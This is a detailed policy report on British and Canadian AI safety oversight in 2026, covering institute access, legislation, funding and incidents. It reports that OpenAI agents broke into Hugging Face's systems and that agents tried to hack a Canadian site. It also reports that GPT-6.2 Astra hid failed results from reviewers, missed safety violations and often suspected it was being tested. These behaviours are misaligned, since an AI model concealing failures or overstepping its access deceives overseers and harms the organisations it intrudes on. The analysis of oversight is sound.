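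Such a model would have been useful to some British organisations in June, as a fallback for summarising documents or answering enquiries, but it would not have replaced Fable 5. Reaching the frontier has so far cost the leading laboratories billions, and a model built for a tiny fraction of that would probably be well behind. Britons who needed a fallback could also have downloaded a Chinese open model, which was only months behind the frontier and which Washington could not switch off. Tarassenko ruled this out "for obvious reasons", presumably because of the security risk of relying on Chinese software.

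A sovereign model would not have helped the institute, because its testers need access to the models that create the danger, and those belong to others. Even if Britain owned an excellent model, it might still have to rely on press reports to learn about Mythos 5.1.

The minister preferred the government's existing plan to specialise in technologies that other countries would need, above all AI hardware. In principle this could protect access, because Washington would hesitate to cut off a supplier it needed. But Britain had no such product to bargain with in September, so Narayan had to rely on persuasion. The hardware plan might provide one in some years' time, if British chip designers succeed against much larger competitors. This is the best argument that industrial strategy could strengthen oversight abroad, but nobody has yet been able to test it.

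### Could a British law have compelled access?

In February 2025 Peter Kyle described a law that would have required the leading laboratories to submit new models to the institute before release. If Parliament had passed it, its effect would have differed in each of the three episodes.

A British duty to give access would have made no difference to the testing in June, since Anthropic had submitted both models voluntarily. Once the export order arrived, the duty would have conflicted with an American prohibition, and a company with its headquarters, staff and computers in the United States would obey the prohibition. The strongest penalty Britain could impose for refusing access would be to keep the model off the British market, which the American order had already done.

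A duty tied to sales in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic was not selling it there. Parliament could write a broader duty covering any powerful model made by a company that does business in Britain, wherever the company sells that model. Anthropic and OpenAI both have British customers and offices, so a court could fine them. But Washington would be much more likely to object to a law that covered models reserved for Americans, and the American testing centre already had instructions to resist foreign rules it considered burdensome.

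The law would have helped most with the September request. The White House had asked the companies to wait and, as far as is known, had not ordered them to. Without a British law, a company that refused would have annoyed its own government to do Britain a favour. The law would have let it reply that it had to submit any model it meant to sell in Britain. American officials would then have had to issue a formal order, let the British test go ahead, or accept that the companies would launch later in Britain than at home. A later British launch seems the most likely outcome. It would have been tolerable for oversight, since the institute would have seen each model before British users did. But British businesses would have waited longer for new tools, which is the consequence a government pursuing growth least wants to impose.

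A British law could not have overruled Washington, but it would have made an informal request harder to carry out. It would also have covered cases where a company withholds a model for its own reasons. Diplomacy cannot rule out such cases, and this was one explanation for the Mythos 5.1 affair.

Anthropic's June statement somewhat weakens the fear that any such law would drive the companies away. The company objected to how American officials had acted, but wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. It was writing about its own government, and a company may support a power in principle but oppose the bill that creates it. Even so, Anthropic could not easily call a much milder British duty to submit models for testing unreasonable.

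Ministers did not take the opportunity. In June they had declined to give the institute the power to delay launches. In July, when a peer asked when Britain would regulate AI, the minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to" and promised a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Parallel Parliament. After the September hold, Narayan used nearly the same wording in his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026): "We will legislate wherever necessary."

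In that speech he also compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said that Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until the state appointed inspectors to enforce them. The comparison works against his own policy, because Britain now has inspectors but no law for them to enforce. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that he also told developers they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Without a law, he had to leave that judgement to them.

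### Testing with other middle powers

Britain was already building ties with other countries' testers. In June a minister told the Lords that its international work included partnerships with national AI security institutes worldwide, according to Parallel Parliament, and the agreement with Australia was then a month old. Partners can divide up the work, share software and check one another's results, but they cannot share a model that none of them has. The American official had spoken of securing American systems before the companies shared models with "partners" in general, so allied institutes would presumably have had to wait too.

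Other middle powers would be more useful to Britain as customers. A company might accept losing the British market for a few weeks, but staying out of Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Australia together would cost it much more. If those countries all required developers to submit models for testing before selling them, and accepted one another's results, each could ask for access with less fear of losing investment to the others. In July, one peer told the Lords that Australia was about to adopt mandatory standards for AI and asked whether Britain would follow. The minister talked about AI growth zones and skills instead.

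Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek common safety standards. The G20 is unlikely to agree on binding duties, because the United States is a member and Trump prefers to let American developers largely police themselves. The technical standards that Narayan wants the institute to help shape are a more realistic aim. They would make it easier for countries to recognise one another's tests, but would not by themselves give anyone access to a model.

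### Staying close to Washington

Britain regained access in October by being on good terms with the White House and asking. This was quick, and nobody has disclosed anything Britain gave in return. The approach also suits the government's economic aims, since ministers want American chips and data centres as well as American models.

But Britain already had close ties with Washington, and the White House made its request despite the 2024 memorandum on joint testing and the Tech Prosperity Deal.

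A firmer version of the policy would be a standing agreement that British and American testers examine each new model together. Washington could still control who learns of a flaw and when, which is what matters to it about going first, and the institute would not have to wait for a separate turn. The Americans would also gain, because the British body has more money and has been testing models for longer. A president could still withdraw from the agreement. It would also give British ministers one more reason to avoid a law that Washington dislikes, and might make the institute slower to publish findings that embarrass American companies.

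Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access. They propose that it work on subjects that need no one's permission, such as how to verify that developers and states are keeping agreements about AI, and how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. They argue that the institute could act as an honest broker on technical questions because neither AI superpower controls it. This approach would protect the institute's standing if access were interrupted again, but would not replace the warning that early tests provide, which let ministers alert British companies before Mythos 5 was launched.

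The protective measures Narayan announced on 12 October included wider use of frontier AI to find weak spots in government systems, after two pilots had found more than 1,000. American companies make most of the best models for this work, so another order like the one in June could deprive Britain of both the tools officials use to repair government networks and the models the institute needs to test.

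## July to December 2026: a new government and a return to the risk of losing control

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and on 22 July he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed the institute since its foundation. His stated aim was economic growth across the whole country. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, gave most attention to a new office, No. 10 North, which would take charge of local growth and the transfer of power to the regions. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), presents AI as a source of prosperity and better public services and mentions no danger from it.

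By the end of November, Burnham was warning a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had gained prominence since he took office, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Where the institute went

Burnham divided DSIT's work among three departments. Science and innovation joined business and trade in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

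The move gave the testers some distance from the promotion of industry. The business department is now responsible for helping innovative firms from early research to expansion, so the officials who court those firms no longer share a Secretary of State with the scientists who test models, as they did under DSIT.

But Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds posts in both departments, according to the copy line of a September letter from Byrne (2026). The Cabinet Office also took charge of spreading AI through the civil service, and officials said they moved strategy, adoption and the institute together because that task was urgent. The testers are therefore further from the officials who want the laboratories' investment but closer to those who want civil servants to use the laboratories' products, and a damaging test result could embarrass either group.

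Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It was to lead the government's whole AI strategy and realise AI's benefits for growth and public services, with support from a prime ministerial adviser. Narayan received a seat at the Cabinet table. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, has served as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. That role gives the institute's testers direct access to Downing Street, but it also involves a senior tester in a strategy that ministers introduced as a plan for growth.

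Burnham could move the institute by announcement because Parliament had never passed the law, promised in 2024, that would have put it on a statutory footing. A later Prime Minister could just as easily return it to a department that promotes industry.

### Escaped agents and AI-assisted attacks

In the month Burnham took office, AI agents belonging to OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. The intrusion raised doubts about whether a laboratory could control its own agents. Most earlier public worry had been about criminals misusing a finished product. In her September letter objecting to Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what companies had to report after such an incident, how confident he was in the developers' own tests, and whether their voluntary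 commitments were still enough (UK Parliament).

The same month Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, said he saw a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten the survival of the human species within ten years. Burnham faced questions about this in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", a phrase that describes hacking and threats from hostile states better than it describes extinction. Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, told members of Parliament in October that researchers still disagree about what the risks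 are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

In the last full week of November, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, forced services offline. Burnham said that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although the investigation was still under way. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He did not give the underlying numbers, and some of the rise may reflect victims who had learned to look for signs of AI. The centre advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

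An attack of this kind is misuse, in which a person directs the AI. It is a strong reason to repair government computers, but it is little evidence of whether an AI system could escape its makers' control. Burnham cited both dangers in a single case for action, and the government's measures also mix them.

### Parliament's dealings with the institute

Liam Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, asked in July to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. It received no confirmation until September, and the date offered fell during the party conference recess, when members would be away. On 7 September Byrne complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

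The institute was moving to a different department during those weeks, which may explain the delay. The complaint is still legitimate, because questioning by members of Parliament is one of the few outside checks on the institute, which keeps many of its results confidential.

Byrne then wrote to Narayan about regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September, denying that he had sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before and enclosing an article he had written for The Times. He promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not mention a bill.

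The institute finally gave evidence on 13 October, at the opening of a long-term inquiry into AI safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first and said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded and described how they worked with the institute. The institute appeared last, alongside senior officials. Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that he had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be, and that officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act. This is a critic's summary, but it is consistent with Narayan's noncommittal letter of three weeks earlier.

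### The October measures

The day before the hearing, ministers had announced measures against AI risks, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most important concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These bodies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would face larger fines for neglecting their defences.

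Ministers said they would explore changes to the bill, and to the rules made under it, to protect essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. They also said they would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). As in aviation, near misses help regulators find weaknesses before anyone is hurt.

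Ministers had made some progress since their growth plan of January 2025, which did not mention loss of control. But the Cabinet Office promised only to consider these changes, and to work out the details with members of Parliament, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". That wording suggests the duties would fall on organisations such as hospitals and power companies. A hospital can report that an AI agent ignored its instructions, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained the agent or change the model. A duty on hospitals would also not require a laboratory to report that its own agents had broken into another company, as happened at Hugging Face. Ministers would have to extend the rules to developers to cover such a case, and they have not said they will.

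The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre also began to plan how the state should respond to an incident involving AI agents, which might unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies officials usually handle. Ministers promised details of support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how developers have built and tested their systems. They noted that some of the field's leading organisations were based in Britain, so the support was partly industrial policy.

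Narayan said in his speech that day that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and that it had to build machines that left people in charge. He gave the institute a significant role in shaping technical standards for the G20 and promised an initial list of areas for progress that afternoon.

### The institute's letter of 29 November

In late November, the institute's directors, including research director Nate Burnikell, raised the risk of losing control directly with the Prime Minister. Their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) reached him the day before he was due to appear before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees.

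They began by observing that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, describes how AI agents write and run code, repair the software that research depends on and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This could create a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which in turn produces more capable AI. If the loop ran without human involvement, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

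The directors supported the claim with figures from two companies, reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures describe how much work the companies hand to AI, not how much faster the research goes as a result, which also depends on computing power and how quickly people can check the findings.

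The directors wrote that if AI systems do more of the research, development could accelerate "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens". One reason to expect this is that faster progress leaves less time to measure a new model's abilities in hacking or biology and to develop protections before the next one arrives. Another is that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation shapes its successor, so an unnoticed fault in one model could affect the design of the next.

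Better safety techniques might solve the problem, but the directors told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They said that current techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that, on the current course, AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm.

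The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal reported alongside the letter, show why the directors were uneasy. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When testers gave it transcripts to review, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when they also showed it a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Companies that automate research will produce too much for people to read and will want AI to check much of it, but a reviewer that misses so many violations cannot do that job. The model also suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. In the records behind the institute's December 2025 report, testers had found only a few cases of models noticing a test. These findings come from different exercises and do not measure a trend, but testers can learn less about a model's ordinary behaviour if it usually suspects a test.

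De Zoete and Burnikell qualified their main conclusion with "though remain highly uncertain". They did not know how far automation would go, or whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement, and their colleagues wrote in the primer that there were reasons progress might slow down. Burnham was less guarded when he told the committee, after reading out the passage on recursive self-improvement, that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". Some press reports attributed those words to the letter, but the transcript shows that they were his own.

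The letter also exposes a gap in the institute's method. Its testers examine models that developers choose to hand over, usually shortly before release. The danger the directors described would arise earlier, inside the companies, while AI systems are doing research on models that no outsider has seen. The institute can follow that work only through what the companies disclose.

The letter gave the Prime Minister a reason to act quickly that his other advisers could not easily dismiss, and he asked the institute to publish it on the day he launched his own proposals. He has not yet had to decide whether to publish unwelcome advice from the institute.

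### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Burnham set out four principles that he hoped would become "global guardrails". The first was control, so that AI does what people want and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in. The second was transparency, which would require developers to be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. The third was independent verification of how developers manage the risks, possibly by experts embedded in the laboratories. Such experts could watch AI research as it happened, which is where the institute's tests are weakest. The fourth was that developers should build AI for good purposes, such as science and medicine, and keep powerful models away from bad actors.

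He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the group's meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and would offer its expertise to other countries. At home, he would chair a new Cabinet committee to pursue AI's opportunities while managing it safely.

Burnham said the proposals had come partly from the laboratories. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, Burnham replied that even some people in the industry had become worried about the pace and thought intervention was needed. He said that "guardrails" was President Trump's word, and that it helped if everyone used the same language. He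 also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute.

An international agreement makes sense because British rules alone could not control research in California or China, but it would be slow. The G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. He has not published a text for the compact, a list of likely signatories or a way to enforce it. The G20 usually works by consensus, so one reluctant member could weaken all four guardrails.

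In the meantime the Prime Minister's Office reported that he had "asked" the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Sunak had made much the same request at Bletchley in 2023.

### Law, money and promises

Of the measures announced between October and early December, none had yet put a new legal duty on the developers of frontier models.

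| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament, not yet law | Duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers, not on model developers as such |
| Rules on loss of control and near misses | Ministers are considering them | Undecided |
| Cover for government services under the bill | Ministers promise an amendment committing them to a review | None |
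| £500 million for testing and cyber defence | In the autumn Budget | None |
| AI Cabinet committee | Announced, with Burnham as chair | None |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December | Not yet known |
| Technical standards from the institute | Details due before the Miami meeting | Voluntary, unless a law adopts them |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Not yet known |

The £500 million is the firmest commitment, but it is unclear how much will reach the institute, because Downing Street did not say how it would divide the money between frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. A tenth for testing would be £50 million, or ten months of the institute's frozen budget. If testing received half, the institute could grow considerably. Officials also described the money as an addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The institute alone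 reportedly received £240 million in that review, so the two figures apparently count different things.

Ministers have neither announced a bill to regulate frontier developers nor ruled one out. In his October speech Narayan took pride in having banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, in standing up to "the richest man in the world", and in announcing a social media ban for children under 16. His government was willing to confront large technology companies over harms with visible victims. Growth cannot fully explain its restraint on frontier AI, because those measures also annoyed American firms. However, frontier developers have more to withhold, including data centres and early access for the testers.

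The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for a law on 18 November, when it identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several match Burnham's guardrails, and Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report. Like Burnham, the committee wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, prompt reports of incidents and controls on what developers do with a model before release, but it wanted Parliament to provide the powers. It found that the state had no statutory right of access to models, no definition of acceptable risk and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, better means of redress and more protection for whistleblowers. Burnham's four principles do not cover the last two.

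The committee thought one statute would not be enough, so it proposed specific rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The general duty would partly answer the old objection that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, because it would leave developers to work out how to prevent harm. But it would be harder to enforce than detailed rules, since a court would have to decide what a careful developer should have foreseen.

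The committee presented all this as a policy for growth, using the same argument about public trust that ministers have used since Bletchley to justify testing without a law. By convention, ministers reply to a committee's report within two months, so their reply is due by mid-January 2027.

### Judgements from outside government

Few critics doubt the quality of the institute's work. The committee called it an internationally recognised centre of expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged it "highly effective", partly because it had brought talented engineers into government for less than companies would pay them. They thought each new story of an AI agent hacking a government made the decision to found the institute look wiser.

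They were concerned that the institute depended on voluntary access, which the recovery in October did not change. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in Parliament's magazine The House, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She described it as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while treading "a delicate path".

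That path has become harder to follow since the letter. Before November the institute could present itself as a technical partner that reported its findings and left policy to others. Its directors have now told the Prime Minister that oversight may fall behind on the present course, and he has repeated their warning in public. The institute's tests depend on the goodwill of the companies setting that course, and a forceful remedy would fall mainly on those companies.

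## Canada: a small institute, a failed law and a minister for AI

Canada adopted a national AI strategy in 2017, six years before Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park. It was the first country to have one, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). That year the federal government gave CIFAR, a Toronto research organisation, $125 million to attract and train AI researchers (sums in this section are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise). The money built up three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and Vector in Toronto. AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes their research and talent as the base of the present strategy.

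The programme was about talent and did not deal with severe risks. Canada already had Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, three of the founders of modern AI, but American companies were often the first to turn Canadian research into products (Forster, *Canada's place at the AI frontier*, 2026). In 2025 private investors put US$4.3 billion into AI in Canada, compared with US$286 billion in the United States. Ministers of both recent governments have wanted to keep more of the profits in Canada.

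### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada also tried to legislate before Britain had decided whether to. In June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, industry minister François-Philippe Champagne introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also covered privacy.

The Act would have required a company to work out whether its system was "high-impact", a category the government would define later in regulations. If it was, the company would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, check that its measures worked, keep records, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused material harm or was likely to. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and, where there was a serious risk of imminent harm, ordered the company to stop using the system or offering it to others.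 Fines could have reached $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater, and more for crimes such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious injury.

No British body can issue a stop order like that for frontier models. But the Act would not have made developers submit models for testing before release. It defined harm as injury, damage or loss to individuals, which fits a biased hiring tool better than an engineered pandemic, and it did not mention loss of control. In late 2023 Champagne proposed amendments that listed which kinds of system counted as high-impact and added duties for general-purpose systems.

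Critics objected that the bill left too much to later regulations, and that its enforcer, an AI and Data Commissioner, would be an official in the ministry that promoted the industry. Businesses worried about the burden. Champagne offered a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, while the bill was still in Parliament. Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support the code, saying Canada needed builders more than referees. Bengio and dozens of other researchers had signed an open letter that year urging members of Parliament to back the Act.

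A committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as Prime Minister and Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ended the session, and government bills that had not passed lapsed with it. The bill therefore failed because of a crisis in the governing party, and the pursuit of growth had little to do with the timing. Still, members had had two and a half years to pass it, and the next government could have reintroduced it.

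### An institute inside a computing budget

The Canadian AI Safety Institute came out of the 2024 federal budget, which allocated $2.4 billion for AI. Of this, $2 billion was for computing power and $50 million, about 2%, was for the institute over five years. The budget also included $5.1 million for the office that would enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law.

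Champagne launched the institute in November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference among the dangers that prompted it. A later briefing for ministers, the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, gives it the broader purpose of advancing scientific understanding of the risks of "the most advanced AI systems" and providing tools to address them.

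Three organisations share the work. The ministry (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) houses a small office for policy and international relations. CIFAR runs a programme in which researchers propose their own projects, and the National Research Council, the government's main laboratory organisation, carries out projects chosen by the government, according to another Government of Canada note. CIFAR received $27 million, more than half of the total. Its announcement lists detecting AI-generated content, helping to evaluate advanced models, safe use in high-risk settings and privacy among the subjects. The international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio leads first guided the programme's priorities, according to CIFAR (2024). That report covers loss of control, so the danger has a place in the research even though ministers did not mention it at the launch.

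This design made good use of existing research centres such as Mila and Vector, so Canada did not need to build one from nothing. It also spread the money thinly among academics, who work to grant timetables. The British institute employs its own engineers, who can start testing a model the day a company hands it over. The Canadian institute tested language models and AI agents with other members of the international network in 2025, but it is not known to have examined a leading laboratory's model before release. In June 2026 ministers still listed "transparent evaluations of AI models" among the things new money would pay for.

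Some testing happens elsewhere in the government. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, has a Frontier AI Lab that evaluates new AI capabilities for use in cyber defence, according to the centre's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence*. The lab's subject is narrower than the institute's, but it is closer to the people who defend government networks.

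### Solomon's first position

Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election in April. In May he appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, as Canada's first minister for AI. In his first speech as minister, in June, Solomon said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit from the technology. He argued that effective rules were hard to make when the United States and China did not want to accept them, and said regulation would come in steps.

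As Michelle Donelan did in her foreword to the British white paper of 2023, the responsible minister publicly gave economic benefit as a reason for fewer rules. His statement is better evidence of an economic motive than anything on record about why Labour postponed its bill.

Solomon then asked a 28-person task force to help him write a new strategy, and his consultation drew more than 11,000 submissions. Critics said the task force leaned too heavily on industry, according to Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*. Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of 2025 but missed that date by five months. By then, public discussion had moved from adopting AI towards its safety and social effects.

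### "AI for All"

Carney launched the strategy on 4 June 2026. It included more than $2 billion of spending, some of it already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026).

The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), drawn up by Solomon's officials, described a country that was good at inventing AI but bad at using it. Only 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and the government wanted 60% by 2034. Officials attributed the low use to low trust and little training. In an international survey Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and half of Canadians regarded AI as a threat to humanity. Officials concluded that trust was "not a brake on innovation" and put the protection of Canadians first among six priorities.

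British ministers had used the same reasoning since 2023, and in Canada too it led to a focus on the dangers people face as customers. The chapter on protection covers deepfakes, disinformation, bias, personal data and "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although half the population had reported fearing for humanity.

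The strategy's main promise on frontier risk was $50 million to expand the Canadian institute. That would double the original budget if the money is all new, but it may not be, since the 2024 figure was also $50 million and the strategy mixed old commitments with new ones. The government also said it would "proactively work with frontier AI companies" to protect critical systems, which leaves access voluntary. It planned a certificate to help buyers recognise trustworthy AI products.

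Some experts complained that the plan lacked detail, including on laws to prevent harm, according to *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. The government partly responded within days. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, which would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly". They would have to lower the risk of harmful content and have protocols for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists a privacy bill and a ban on social media for under-16s among the government's moves that fortnight.

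Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the campaign group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the chatbot measures an important first step whose value would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted the government to go further against models that flatter their users (Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). In July Solomon opened a consultation on the transparency of AI systems (The Canadian Press' *Human or AI bot?*, 2026). In September he promised a digital regulator "with teeth" (BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, 2026).

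A year after warning against too much regulation, the minister was proposing binding duties on American chatbot companies. As in Britain, a growth policy did not prevent action on harms that parents and voters could see. The duties described in June concern what a chatbot tells its users. They would not enable officials to examine a model before its launch or to learn that a laboratory's agents had escaped from a test.

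### Cohere, the national champion

Canada has spent far more on a single AI company, Cohere, than on its safety institute. Cohere was founded in Toronto in 2019 and builds models for businesses and governments that want control over their data. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, once worked with Hinton.

In December 2024, a month after the institute's launch, Chrystia Freeland, then finance minister, announced up to $240 million for Cohere, the first investment under a $2 billion computing strategy unveiled the day before (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). The $240 million was nearly five times the institute's five-year budget. "We know now that our priorities must be economic growth," Freeland said (Government of Canada, *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). The next March, the Government of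 Canada (2025) confirmed that the money was going towards a $725 million project to give Cohere computing power in a new Canadian data centre.

In April 2026 Cohere said that it would merge with the German company Aleph Alpha, as Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*. Six months later Carney announced that the state would buy a stake of up to $1.6 billion, alongside private investors that included the chipmaker Nvidia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what the company promised in return:

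- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- at least $1.7 billion for more computing infrastructure in the country by the same year;
- Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters;
- research partnerships and openings for students;
- continued cooperation with the country's safety institute on making advanced AI safe.

Matt Clifford had argued in his British growth plan that a stake in a national champion would give a government influence over how frontier AI is run. Canada's deal with Cohere is an early test of that idea. Ministers obtained measurable promises on jobs, computing and location, and will pay in stages as the company reports on them. On safety, Cohere promised only to continue its existing practices, and the terms give the government no stated right to test a model or delay its release. With $1.6 billion to spend, the government could probably have obtained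 such rights if it had asked.

Carney's office expects the money to let Cohere develop "far more advanced models". If Cohere got nearer to the frontier, the government's stake would matter more for oversight, because the Canadian institute would be judging a company partly owned by its own government. Solomon's portfolio adds to the difficulty, since he is responsible both for AI and for the economic development agency for southern Ontario, Cohere's home region.

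### What 2026 changed

In April Raquel Dancho, the Conservatives' industry critic, said she was glad that Solomon seemed to take the threat from Anthropic's Mythos seriously, but that Canada lacked the updated laws to cope with it (Osman, 2026, *Canada is vulnerable to Anthropic's Mythos, says Conservative industry critic*).

The American export order of 12 June came eight days after Carney launched his strategy, so it cannot have caused the strategy's emphasis on sovereignty. The order may have strengthened the case for the Cohere stake, and so may OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit a new model to the United States (AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, writes that the aim is to rely less on both the United States and China. Carney's statement spoke of "choice"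 and did not mention the order. Solomon had argued for sovereign alternatives in general terms since at least July (BetaKit, 2026, *Q&A*), and the government had been financing Cohere since 2024.

On 30 September the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website. The government saw no sign that its systems had been compromised, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched those of agents it had linked to the company (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt*). Two months later the government detected unauthorised activity in its networks, apparently involving AI tools, and warned that some public services might go offline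 (Associated Press' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, 2026).

Solomon's language changed over these months, and in November he called the safety of Canadians "our number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). His main response was diplomatic. He gathered ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September, and Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations three days later. On 22 September Solomon discussed an international AI safety organisation with his counterparts in the G7 group of large economies (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December, days after the second incident, he said that a global safety board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

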